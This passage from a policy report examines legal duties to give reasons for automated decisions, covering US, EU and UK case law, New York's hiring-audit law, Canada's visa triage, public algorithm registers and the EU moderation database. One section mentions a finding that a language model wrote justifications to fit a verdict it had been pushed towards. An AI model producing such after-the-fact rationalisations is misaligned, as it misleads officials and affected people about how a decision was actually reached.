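A deployer can choose whether to tell a language model that someone will review its recommendation, but in many countries the law requires public officials to explain why they refused a benefit or changed a policy. If they fail to, a court can set the decision aside. Companies have fewer duties of this kind, but European law lets people ask how a company's program reached a decision about them.

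### What the duty is meant to do

Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, sort the purposes of legal reason-giving by who benefits. Having to give reasons makes the decision-maker slow down, and she may notice gaps in her argument as she writes. A caseworker who tries to explain why she suspects an applicant may find that nothing in the file supports her suspicion, and that she can't justify the decision she first favoured. Giving reasons also treats the person affected as someone who can understand and object, and gives that person something specific to challenge.

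Reasons give a reviewing court something to examine. American courts expect an agency to state the facts and law behind a decision, show which alternatives it considered, and answer comments that opposed its choice. Giving reasons can also make people trust the institution as a whole.

The benefit to the decision-maker is what this report means by discipline. This literature supports it mostly with legal scholars' reasoning about how officials are likely to behave. The experiments on people suggest that the scholars are right only under certain conditions.

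Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that automation removes most of these benefits because a model, unlike an official, does not worry about an appeal. They consider it dangerous that generated explanations can still make people trust the system, since that trust no longer depends on anyone having decided more carefully. A legal duty could still influence designers and managers, but only if it required them to justify their own choices.

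### Why American courts ignore later reasons

The US Supreme Court case *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) concerned DACA, a programme for about 700,000 people who had come to the country as children. It protected them from deportation and let them work and receive some benefits. In September 2017, the acting head of the department, Elaine Duke, ended the programme, giving only one reason, that it was unlawful.

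A lower court found Duke's explanation for ending DACA inadequate and gave the department 90 days to issue a fuller one. Her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, then wrote a memorandum with three reasons: DACA was unlawful, its legality was at least doubtful, and ending it was good policy. The Supreme Court refused to consider the second and third reasons because Duke had not relied on them.

A court reviewing an agency's decision looks only at the grounds the agency gave when it acted. If those grounds are inadequate, the agency can either explain its original reasoning more fully, without adding new reasons, or make a new decision on new grounds and follow the procedures that a new decision requires. Nielsen chose to explain Duke's decision instead of making her own, so she was limited to Duke's reason.

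Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that making the department decide again before anyone could consider Nielsen's reasons would be a useless formality. He also thought that the rule restricted only what lawyers may argue in court, not what the head of an agency may say. The majority answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". It gave three reasons for the rule:

- People affected by a decision can respond to it fully and in time only if they know its grounds.
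- Reasons given at the time are less likely to be ones that an agency found convenient once somebody sued it.
- Courts and opponents should not have to chase a justification that keeps changing.

Kavanaugh's objection has some force, because everyone agreed that the department was allowed to end DACA, and it might have reached the same result after repeating the procedure. But the majority also found that Duke had overlooked two important questions: whether to keep the protection from deportation while ending the benefits, and how far people had planned their studies, jobs and families around the programme. Considering those questions before deciding might change an official's decision, but an official who has already decided is more likely to look for reasons why the answers would not have mattered.

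### The legal counterpart of early notice

In Tetlock's murder-trial experiment, people judged the evidence better only if they knew before reading it that they would have to justify their verdict. Under the timing rule, an official likewise knows before she acts that a court will hold her to the reasons she has when she acts, so she has to look for weaknesses in them beforehand.

But the rule only controls when she states her reasons. She can still make up her mind after reading the first page of a file, then write a careful defence before signing the decision. A court would treat those reasons as timely, even though a psychologist might call them defensive bolstering.

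American courts also judge mainly an agency's process. They ask whether the agency considered the relevant factors and avoided a clear error, without substituting their own judgement. In the forecasting tournament, forecasters held accountable for their process wrote more persuasive comments but made somewhat less accurate forecasts. Agencies may similarly learn to write decisions that courts uphold without making better decisions.

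The effort can also be large. Caputo describes a recent revision of the American limit on fine particles in the air. Changing that one number took three years, during which the agency processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction to the new rule. Some of that work may have improved the number, but some was probably what he calls defensive documentation, written to protect the decision from lawsuits.

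#### European and English law

European Union law generally requires the Union's institutions to give reasons for their decisions. Brandes (2026) explains in *Record Sufficiency* that an institution must clearly disclose the reasoning it followed, and that courts treat a missing or inadequate statement of reasons as a procedural fault, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance. The statement must set out the facts and legal points that decided the matter, but it does not have to answer every argument.

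The European rule on timing resembles the American one. In *Michel v Parliament* (1981), the Court of Justice held that the person affected should in principle receive the reasons together with the decision. An institution that failed to give reasons cannot correct the failure by disclosing them during the court case.

English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but statute or fairness often requires them. Courts are wary of reasons given after the decision, though they sometimes accept them. In *Ermakov*, a homelessness case from 1995, the Court of Appeal said that a council could use later evidence to clarify its reasons but not to alter them fundamentally.

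Brandes also cites earlier work by Jennifer Cobbe, a legal scholar, who warns that public bodies may justify automated decisions after the fact. She suggests that the law may need a way for the official named as the decision-maker to show that they did not simply adopt a program's output.

### The right to an explanation in European law

These general duties developed around human officials. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals directly with decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only in certain circumstances. People subject to them can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", and in most cases can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

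In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice limited what had seemed an easy way for deployers to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions, which was to have an employee approve each result. The case concerned a German credit agency whose score had led a bank to refuse a loan. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could not get an explanation from the bank, which did not know how the agency calculated the score, or from the agency, which would not count as having made a decision.

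After *SCHUFA*, Amsterdam's claim that Smart Check involved no automated decision-making is weaker than it looks, because it depends on how strongly the employees who checked its flags relied on them in practice. It would also matter whether an investigation affects an applicant as seriously as a refused loan, which the German case did not settle.

#### What the company has to disclose

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a mobile operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The credit agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it disclosed a score that showed very good credit. According to the court in Vienna, there were clear signs that the refusal was based on a different assessment.

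The Vienna court asked an expert what CK would need. He listed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the formula gave to each factor about her, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, he added a list of scores the company had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt this list. It held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex. The Vienna court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the data about CK had been different.

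That kind of statement is a counterfactual explanation, which Pamuk criticised for treating the outcome as the applicant's own doing. It can still help an applicant find an error, for instance if she learns that a wrong address changed the outcome.

The court's words "actually applied" made it a legal requirement that an explanation be faithful to the calculation used. Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain why its assessment differed from the favourable score it had shown CK, and could not substitute a plausible account of some other calculation. The GDPR therefore requires an explanation of what happened, while the general duty on public bodies requires the grounds on which they defend a decision. A company could meet this GDPR requirement by accurately describing the rule it used, even if nobody would want to defend that rule.

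CK would still have difficulty checking what she was told. The expert's list of other people's scores would have let her compare cases, as the simulated auditors did to find patterns that no single defendant could see. But the list contained other people's data, and Dun & Bradstreet also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company making such claims must give the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access where a trade secret was at stake.

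This arrangement gives the best evidence to the regulator or court, which is the audience most able to use it if it has the time and expertise. CK's case suggests that time may be a problem. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, but the European judgment that established what the company owed her came more than five years later.

The right to an explanation also has no strict rule about timing, so a company may write its explanation after someone requests it, as long as the explanation describes what the company did. This makes the right more useful for correcting decisions than for getting companies to think in advance about how they will justify them, although a company that expects many requests has a reason to choose a model it can explain.

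#### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used for credit and public benefits. A person seriously affected by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be solely automated, so an employee's approval would not defeat her claim. She could also ask how much weight the employee gave the output, which an explanation of the model alone would leave out.

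The date from which people can rely on this right is less certain. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It is unclear from these dates alone whether Article 86 is also delayed. The article is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system in the chapter that contains them. A deployer that received a request before December 2027 could therefore dispute the request.

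### Two secret scores in American courts

American law has no equivalent general right to an explanation, so people have challenged secret scores under the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires fair procedures when the state takes away someone's liberty or property. Courts reached different results in two well-known cases.

Houston's school district used scores that a private company calculated from students' test results to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The company kept its formula and code secret, even from the district. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were correct, and he let their due process claim go to trial. He reasoned that if a public body's use of a secret program conflicts with due process, the remedy is to end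 that use, and he did not order the company to reveal its secrets.

The judge rejected a separate claim that the scores were too unreliable for any rational employer to use. The teachers' strongest argument was therefore that they could not find mistakes in their scores. The district had also told teachers that correcting one score would mean rerunning the analysis for everyone, which could change other teachers' scores, so even a proven error might have been hard to correct. The parties settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

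In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of COMPAS, a risk-assessment program, at sentencing. Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison sentence after a report to the judge included a high COMPAS score. He argued that he could not challenge the score's scientific validity because the company behind the program would not disclose how it weighed the factors. The court upheld the sentence. It held that Loomis could check the answers and public records used to produce the score, and that the score had not determined the outcome.

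The court required any report containing a COMPAS score to warn judges that the method is secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about its treatment of minorities. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

Warnings may make a judge more sceptical, but they don't help her or the defendant find an error in a particular score. The judge must also give independent reasons, but if the score has influenced her, she can usually find other facts, such as the defendant's record, that support the same sentence. Her written reasons would then be acceptable whether or not the score had changed her mind.

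*Loomis* also gives deployers a reason to describe a score as one factor among several. *SCHUFA* handles this problem better because its test depends on how people actually use the score, so a court needs records of what they did with it.

### What a record has to preserve

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) starts from English judicial review, in which courts treat a decision as a process that begins before anyone decides and continues through its effects. The paper proposes keeping records at every stage of an automated system's life, from commissioning and the choice of training data to individual decisions and later investigations. An explanation of the model would miss faults that arise elsewhere, such as when an office uses the model for a purpose its designers never intended.

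Information is often missing because the people responsible did not realise it would matter and so did not record it. Cobbe and colleagues call this "unwitting opacity". Telling designers early what a court will want to see could prevent it. Keeping every record would not solve the problem, because a deployer can bury the important choices in thousands of pages, deliberately or by accident.

Brandes sets out what the record of a single decision should contain. Someone who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, determine what it may be relied on for, repeat the reasoning and challenge it. He derives ten questions from these four uses. The right-hand column applies them to a hypothetical decision by an Amsterdam employee to investigate an applicant whom Smart Check had flagged.

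| Question | What the record might contain |
|---|---|
| What was asserted, and by whom? | The flag, and the employee's view that the application merits investigation |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | Two addresses on file conflict, and there may be an innocent reason |
| On what material did someone decide? | The 15 inputs as they stood that day, and any documents the employee read |
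| Who decided? | The employee, not "the system" |
| Under which rule, and how did she apply it? | The model version, the threshold of 0.56 and the city's criteria for investigating |
| What was the result, and how far does it extend? | An investigation of this application only |
| What does the result not establish? | That the applicant has committed fraud |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | The address data are correct |
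| Can anyone repeat the decision? | The score, if the city keeps the model, but not the employee's judgement |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | A named office, and the kinds of error it will correct |

Software can check whether such a record is complete and consistent, but not whether it is true. Brandes showed this with an invented record of a disputed decision about how to label an item in a dataset. He changed it to say that everyone had agreed, and the false version passed all four of his automatic checks. A reviewer could have caught the lie only by comparing the record with something the decision-maker had not written, such as the labelling platform's log.

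In a second invented record, every statement was true but the decision was wrong. A program had applied a rule to a change made before a medical study started, though the rule covered only changes made afterward. This record also passed the checks, but a reader could find the mistake by comparing two dates. A good record therefore helps an audience correct a bad decision even when it didn't prevent it.

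The records that people write because the law requires them give less reason for optimism. European law requires online platforms to state their reasons when they restrict a user's content or account. Brandes examined 25 of these statements from a public database, each from a different platform. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, or 24 under a stricter reading. One platform filled the required field for the facts with the French word for "empty". The sample is small, a language model graded the statements before Brandes checked the grades, and users may have received fuller reasons.

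He also cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues. Most of those who had seen record-keeping change their organisation thought the change was for the better, but some described colleagues adjusting the content of records or falsifying them.

A record of one decision is not enough to justify the model behind it. Caputo proposes that American agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system they use in administrative action, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. In an inventory updated in April 2026, federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them as high-impact.

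He would also extend the timing rule to software by treating some updates to a model as amendments to the rule it applies, so an agency would have to follow a formal procedure before using the new version. If Amsterdam wanted to reweight its training data, for instance, officials would have to defend the effect on parents as well as on foreign nationals before using the new scores on any applicant. Deciding which updates are important enough to require the procedure is difficult. If every small change counted, an agency might leave known errors in place to avoid it.

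### Reasons drafted by a language model

An agency could give a finished file to a language model and ask for a paragraph of reasons. None of the judgments discussed here concerned such a paragraph, but their principles suggest that whether it satisfies the duty to give reasons depends on how the agency uses the model.

Suppose an official investigates an applicant because two addresses conflict, and records that reason. Months later, the agency uses a model to draft a fuller statement for court. Under the American rule, the draft may elaborate on the addresses. If it adds that the applicant's bank deposits looked suspicious, which the official never considered, that is a post hoc reason. The objection is that the reason was added after the decision, so it applies even if the deposits are real, and whether a person or a machine noticed them.

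In another office, a scoring program decides and a language model then writes the refusal letter from the applicant's file, with no information about how the score was calculated. The letter might describe the file accurately and still fail the requirement in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because it would not describe the procedure the office actually applied. If the model instead put a correct breakdown of the score into plain language, the letter could meet the requirement.

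The case is harder when a model produces the recommendation and the reasons together, and an official reads and signs them before the decision takes effect. The reasons are given in time, but the model may have written them to fit its verdict, as Lu and colleagues found when they pushed a model towards "yes" or "no". The official may also have signed because the reasons were well written.

Courts care when reasons were written partly because timing is a rough sign of sincerity. An official who writes her reasons when she decides has had less opportunity to invent better ones. A language model can write a polished justification for either outcome in seconds, before anyone signs, so the date on the document is much weaker evidence of how the decision was made.

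An official who struggles to write reasons for a decision may realize that the decision is unsound. She is less likely to get that warning if a model drafts the reasons, because a model can usually produce them easily. An agency could preserve some of this benefit by having her record her own grounds before she sees the draft and by keeping both versions. A court could then compare them and be suspicious of any ground that appears only in the model's version.

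## Registers, audits and notices observed in use

A record written for a court has at least one likely reader. Other rules require deployers to publish information about their systems for the general public. Such a rule could change a deployer's behavior even if nobody reads the document, because the deployer expects that somebody might. Correcting a fault after publication, however, requires a reader who finds it and has some way to get the deployer to act. The number of published documents does not show whether either effect has occurred.

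### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

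The audit compares how often the tool favours people of each sex and each race or ethnicity. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

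#### Silence that nobody can interpret

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers in autumn 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might, and found audits from 18 and notices from 13.

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether this is mass disobedience, although it looks like it. The law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its hiring meets this definition. Two employers could use the same tool, and only one would need an audit if the other said its recruiters gave the score less weight.

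An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, consider itself exempt, be waiting for an auditor, or be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, but employers with bad results may have withheld them. *Auditing Work*, a companion study, reports that auditors said many, if not most, tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and taken it down before the students began.

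Withholding a bad audit may be cheaper for an employer than publishing it. The highest fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, whereas a published low ratio could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. Under this law, the threat of a lawsuit, which might have given employers a reason to fix their tools, also gives them a reason not to publish their audits.

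#### Who could read the audits

The students often found nothing within 30 minutes, after clicking through an average of 17 pages for a notice and 19 for an audit. Employers had put the information in page footers, menus and lists of frequently asked questions. None of the audits explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. Even job seekers who understood the ratios would not know whether human recruiters were more biased than the tool, because no law requires employers to publish that comparison. Job seekers also cannot sue under Local Law 144, and can insist on a different selection process only if another law entitles them to one.

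Researchers with much more time also had trouble finding audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 116 audits, in 44 reports, by November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the previous one, which erased the old figures that readers would need to compare with the new ones to tell whether a tool had improved.

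Many audits also lacked information about applicants' sex or race. Suppose, in the example above, another 20 applicants had not stated their sex and none advanced. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 120, or 0.33, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for such missing data, they found that many of the audited tools could be below the four-fifths threshold.

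#### The comptroller's review

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the state comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

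Both offices had the same published documents, so their findings differed because of how they read them. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. That may improve enforcement, but it does not yet show that any hiring tool has improved.

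There is some evidence that employers changed their practices. One told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it uses automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reports that some employers were avoiding the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. This counts as discipline if the recruiters who took over from the tools choose better, but nobody measured that.

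*Null Compliance* suggests that the law is most likely to do good by making employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them. This would be anticipation, and it could happen even if no job seeker ever opened an audit. So far, the evidence for it is mainly what employers say about themselves.

### Canada's visa triage

Canadian federal departments must complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they use an automated decision system. The assessment is a questionnaire, and the answers determine an impact level from I to IV, which sets the safeguards the department must adopt. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares one of these assessments with what visa applicants say to each other online.

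The system sorts applications for temporary visas from people outside Canada. Das and colleagues read the immigration department's assessment and a review of the model by the National Research Council, a federal research body. They also collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. A program grouped the posts by topic, and the researchers read and coded the three groups that dealt specifically with temporary visas, which made up about 5% of the posts.

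#### What the government disclosed

The published documents disclose a good deal about the procedure. The system sorts applications by complexity and can approve an applicant's eligibility automatically, but only officers can refuse an applicant, and they make the final decision on every application. The department says it does not tell officers the system's rules or its analysis, so that these do not influence their judgement.

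The model is a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests. The National Research Council endorsed retraining it every three months and also recommended trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

The documents give little detail about which facts the tree uses, how it defines complexity, or how an application's category affects what happens next. The department reports that it has processes to test for bias and to log when officers override the system, but the assessment repeatedly records that such material is not public. The form also limits what outsiders can learn, because only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a long answer.

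#### What applicants could not learn

One applicant for a transit visa reported having C$1,500 for a stopover of about four hours. The refusal letter said his assets and financial situation were insufficient, and a friend asked the forum, "Is this not enough?" Others asked whether holding an American visa would speed up an application or whether a family should apply together. They answered one another by comparing cases, as the drivers who pooled their Uber data did, but they used anecdotes instead of company records.

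Waiting was another common subject. One person reported that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to over 390, while another had received an answer after 270. People were trying to plan weddings, jobs and a birth around these estimates. The assessment rated the system as having "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms, partly because the system automates only favourable decisions. That reasoning leaves out the people whose applications the system does not speed up.

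Lawyers who rely on the same public documents can't find the missing details there either. The department consulted immigration lawyers about the system. Das and colleagues mention lawyers' complaints about generic refusals, but those complaints concern Chinook, a separate spreadsheet tool. The study included no interviews with lawyers.

Das and colleagues conclude that the documents make the system understandable to auditors but not to applicants. This is persuasive about waiting times, which the triage may well affect, but less so about refusals, because officers make those without seeing the system's analysis. A complete description of the decision tree would not have told the transit passenger how much money was enough. The forum posts also can't represent all applicants, and they rarely mention the algorithm.

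The study does not show whether any applicant had read the assessment, or whether publishing it changed how the system sorts people. The assessment may have affected the system through its level of II, which required a peer review, quarterly reviews, basic bias testing and a way for officers to override the system. These safeguards apply whether or not the public reads the assessment, so any improvement from them would be due to the rules attached to that level rather than to an audience of applicants.

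### Public registers in Britain and New York

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template on which public bodies describe how and why they use an algorithmic tool. It covers tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public", according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Murray, 2026, *Government Departments*). The government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use it.

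The number of records rose quickly after that. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the government's Data in government blog, reported 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months. By August 2026 there were 136 records from 73 public bodies, according to an outside count, Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*.

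The rule was not enough by itself. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to use the standard, says in Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* that teams do not immediately submit records just because people at a meeting agreed that they should. Her office had to draw up a plan for working with the teams.

*UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* reports that departments met a commitment to publish records of all the relevant tools they had identified as of March 2025. The commitment did not cover the public bodies attached to departments, and a tool that nobody had identified would have no record. The official *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows exemptions, for example where publication would harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game the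 system. A missing record is therefore nearly as ambiguous as a missing audit in New York.

There is much less evidence about use. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that in March 2026 officials evaluated how well the records increase public understanding of the tools and trust in their use. Understanding would at least help people ask better questions. Trust is a poor measure of discipline because a well-written record could raise it while the tool kept making the same mistakes.

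New York City publishes a yearly list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use, separate from the audits of private employers. The city says the March 2026 list contained a record number of tools. In a follow-up to an earlier audit, the state comptroller found that the list was still incomplete and that the city relied on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city also had no formal process for handling public concerns about AI, including concerns about tools on the list.

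A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to provide one. The city was due to create it by June 2026, and in August City Hall said the budget included six positions for it. If the office has to answer complaints and can make agencies respond, the list, unlike Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check, could become part of an accountability relation in Bovens's sense.

### Europe's database of moderation decisions

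The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send the reasons they give users for removing or restricting content to a public database run by the European Commission, leaving out personal data. *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains that the database has an entry for every decision, whereas earlier reports gave only totals for periods of six months or more.

In early September 2026, the European Commission listed 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 active platforms for the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms reported that 43% of the decisions were fully automated.

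These totals are a limited guide to how platforms moderate speech. *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly · 2023*, one person's repackaging of the data, shows that a few marketplaces dominate them, with Google Shopping alone removing hundreds of millions of product listings a month. A change in how one marketplace checks its listings could therefore shift the automated share for the whole database, even if no social network changed its practices.

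#### The quality of the reasons

The law requires reasons to be as precise and specific as reasonably possible. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that there is no benchmark for this, so each platform decides how much detail to give. The database form has 35 fields. One asks for a general category from a list of 17, but two fields that could add detail are optional. According to earlier research cited in the paper, platforms typically report only that the content broke their terms and conditions. Consistent with this, the most commonly reported violation in the Commission's own summary is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

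Brandes notes that studies also find large differences between platforms in what they submit. In his own small sample, most statements had no free text explaining the violation. Generic reasons leave a reader with little to check, even when the decision is right. A platform may correctly remove a counterfeit watch and still write a useless explanation.

The European database collects far more cases than Zhou and Joachims's simulated auditors had. Those auditors found the race-based system because they had the facts of each case as well as the decisions, but an entry in the database normally gives the platform's description of a post, not the post itself. Researchers can compare how often platforms automate decisions or cite a rule, but they generally can't see whether platforms treated two similar posts differently.

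#### Fifty million reversals

Users have had more visible success by appealing. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* says that users submitted 165 million appeals to the platforms' internal systems in two years, and that 30% of them, or close to 50 million, led to reversals.

The Commission published the 30% figure while defending the law against American criticism, and Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* describes it as support for the claim that the law is not a censorship tool. The figure shows that many users got a decision changed, but not how many would have succeeded under the platforms' earlier procedures. It also does not mean that 30% of all moderation decisions were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case.

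A successful appeal corrects only one decision, and the program may make the same mistake with the next post. To tell whether appeals discipline the system, a researcher would have to check whether platforms make a given mistake less often after many users have successfully appealed against it. A falling reversal rate would not be enough evidence, because a platform could also lower the rate by rejecting more appeals.

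None of these reversals depends on the public database, because users appeal in response to notices about their own posts. Such notices are closer to the individual rights to reasons discussed earlier than to a public register.

### Answering to the public or to auditors

Few people will read a 35-field form or a table of impact ratios, so many rules rely on someone to read these documents on the public's behalf. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, distinguish direct public accountability, where an institution opens its systems to everybody, from indirect public accountability, where it opens them to auditors. They argue that both can make officials accountable to the public. By their definition, an auditor has a right to ask specific questions and receive truthful answers, but doesn't need the power to punish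 anyone as long as somebody else, such as a court, has it.

Loi and Spielkamp give four reasons for opening a system to the public:

- Exposure may deter misconduct.
- Outsiders may spot problems that the institution has missed.
- People can make an informed choice about whether to use the system.
- Citizens can debate how officials govern them.

The first three reasons depend on what openness achieves, and Loi and Spielkamp accept that this may be disappointing. The public may pay attention only to the few cases that the media take up, a small group of experts may be better at finding faults, and people dealing with a public office often have no alternative. The fourth reason would hold even if openness improved nothing, because citizens in a democracy are entitled to answers from those who govern them. Like Lazar's argument about legitimacy, it supports accountability whether or not accountability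 disciplines the systems.

An auditor is a more demanding audience than someone reading a website, because she can examine confidential data that an office could not publish and keep asking until she gets a proper answer. But auditors' powers vary widely. Under Local Law 144, the employer hires the auditor and posts the results, and often neither has direct access to the vendor's training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law also leaves open how the auditor gains access to the tool, what evidence to collect, and whether to examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process. *Auditing Work*, based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law has not established an effective auditing regime.

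The state comptroller came closer to what Loi and Spielkamp describe. His staff did not work for the department, chose their own tests, such as the calls to the hotline, and reported publicly. Their review led the department to promise changes during the same audit process, whereas two years of posted audits had led it to identify one problem.

Auditors can also miss what matters to the people affected. The National Research Council mainly examined how Canada's visa model was built and tested, while applicants worried about waiting and what officers wanted to see. An auditor who answers only the questions in her brief may approve a system even though a few questions from its users would expose serious problems.

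A fixed list of measures creates another problem, as one would expect from the experiments on known audiences. Under Local Law 144, vendors know exactly which ratios the auditor will calculate, and these cover sex and race but not age, disability or pregnancy. A vendor could improve the listed ratios while the unlisted ones got worse, as happened with Smart Check. Letting auditors choose some comparisons after the tool is final would reduce this risk.

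### What a study would need to show discipline

Most studies of these rules count documents or assess their quality. A study of whether the rules discipline automated decision systems would have to trace their effects further. For Local Law 144, the steps might be as follows.

| Step | What a researcher would have to measure |
|---|---|
| Published | The share of employers with a covered tool that post an audit, using a list of tools that does not depend on their own reports |
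| Read | Who opens the audits, and what applicants, journalists and regulators ask about them |
| Acted on | Complaints, investigations, and demands that employers make of their vendors |
| Changed | Whether the tool selects different people from the same set of applicants |
| Improved | Whether the new selection is better on measures that the researcher chose beforehand |

A change at the fourth step would suggest anticipation if there had been no readers at the second step. If the change came only after complaints, it would more likely be a correction.

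The researcher would also need to know what would have happened without the law. Because many employers lease the same tools, she could compare their hiring in New York with their hiring in other cities, before and after July 2023. Suppose the average impact ratio for women rose from 0.74 to 0.82 in New York and from 0.75 to 0.80 elsewhere. The rise of 0.05 elsewhere suggests that most of New York's rise of 0.08 would have happened anyway, leaving 0.03 as the law's apparent effect.

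This comparison could miss a benefit of the law. If a vendor responded to New York's audits by improving its tool for all customers, ratios would rise everywhere and the law would appear to have had no effect. The researcher could look for such cases by asking vendors for date-stamped versions of their models and running the same applications through each one.

A higher ratio would not prove that hiring had improved either, because an employer could bring every ratio close to 1 by choosing applicants at random. The study would need to measure whether the people selected could do the job. It would also need to include employers that had dropped their tools, since their recruiters' decisions are also a result of the law.

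Governments could make such studies much easier by introducing publication rules in stages. Britain is already extending its standard this way, but it started with central departments, whose tools may differ from those of other public bodies. If it chose at random which of the remaining bodies had to publish first, researchers could compare the error rates of tools at those bodies with the rates at bodies still waiting. They would need access to both groups' error rates from the start.

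## Systems that were changed or withdrawn after public scrutiny

Nobody has yet run a study that could show how often disclosure rules improve a system. But heavy criticism led agencies to change or withdraw some systems, and inquiries later established what officials had known and what they had told the public. These cases show in more detail than any register how decision-makers respond to an audience.

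### Sixty-one cancelled systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 automated systems that governments had paused, cancelled or banned in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. The researchers, from the Data Justice Lab, asked experts and campaigners for examples and searched news reports and official documents until September 2020. They then studied 12 of the systems in detail and interviewed 23 people.

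The table shows the reasons they recorded most often.

| Reason | Systems | Share of 61 |
|---|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 | 43% |
| Critical press investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
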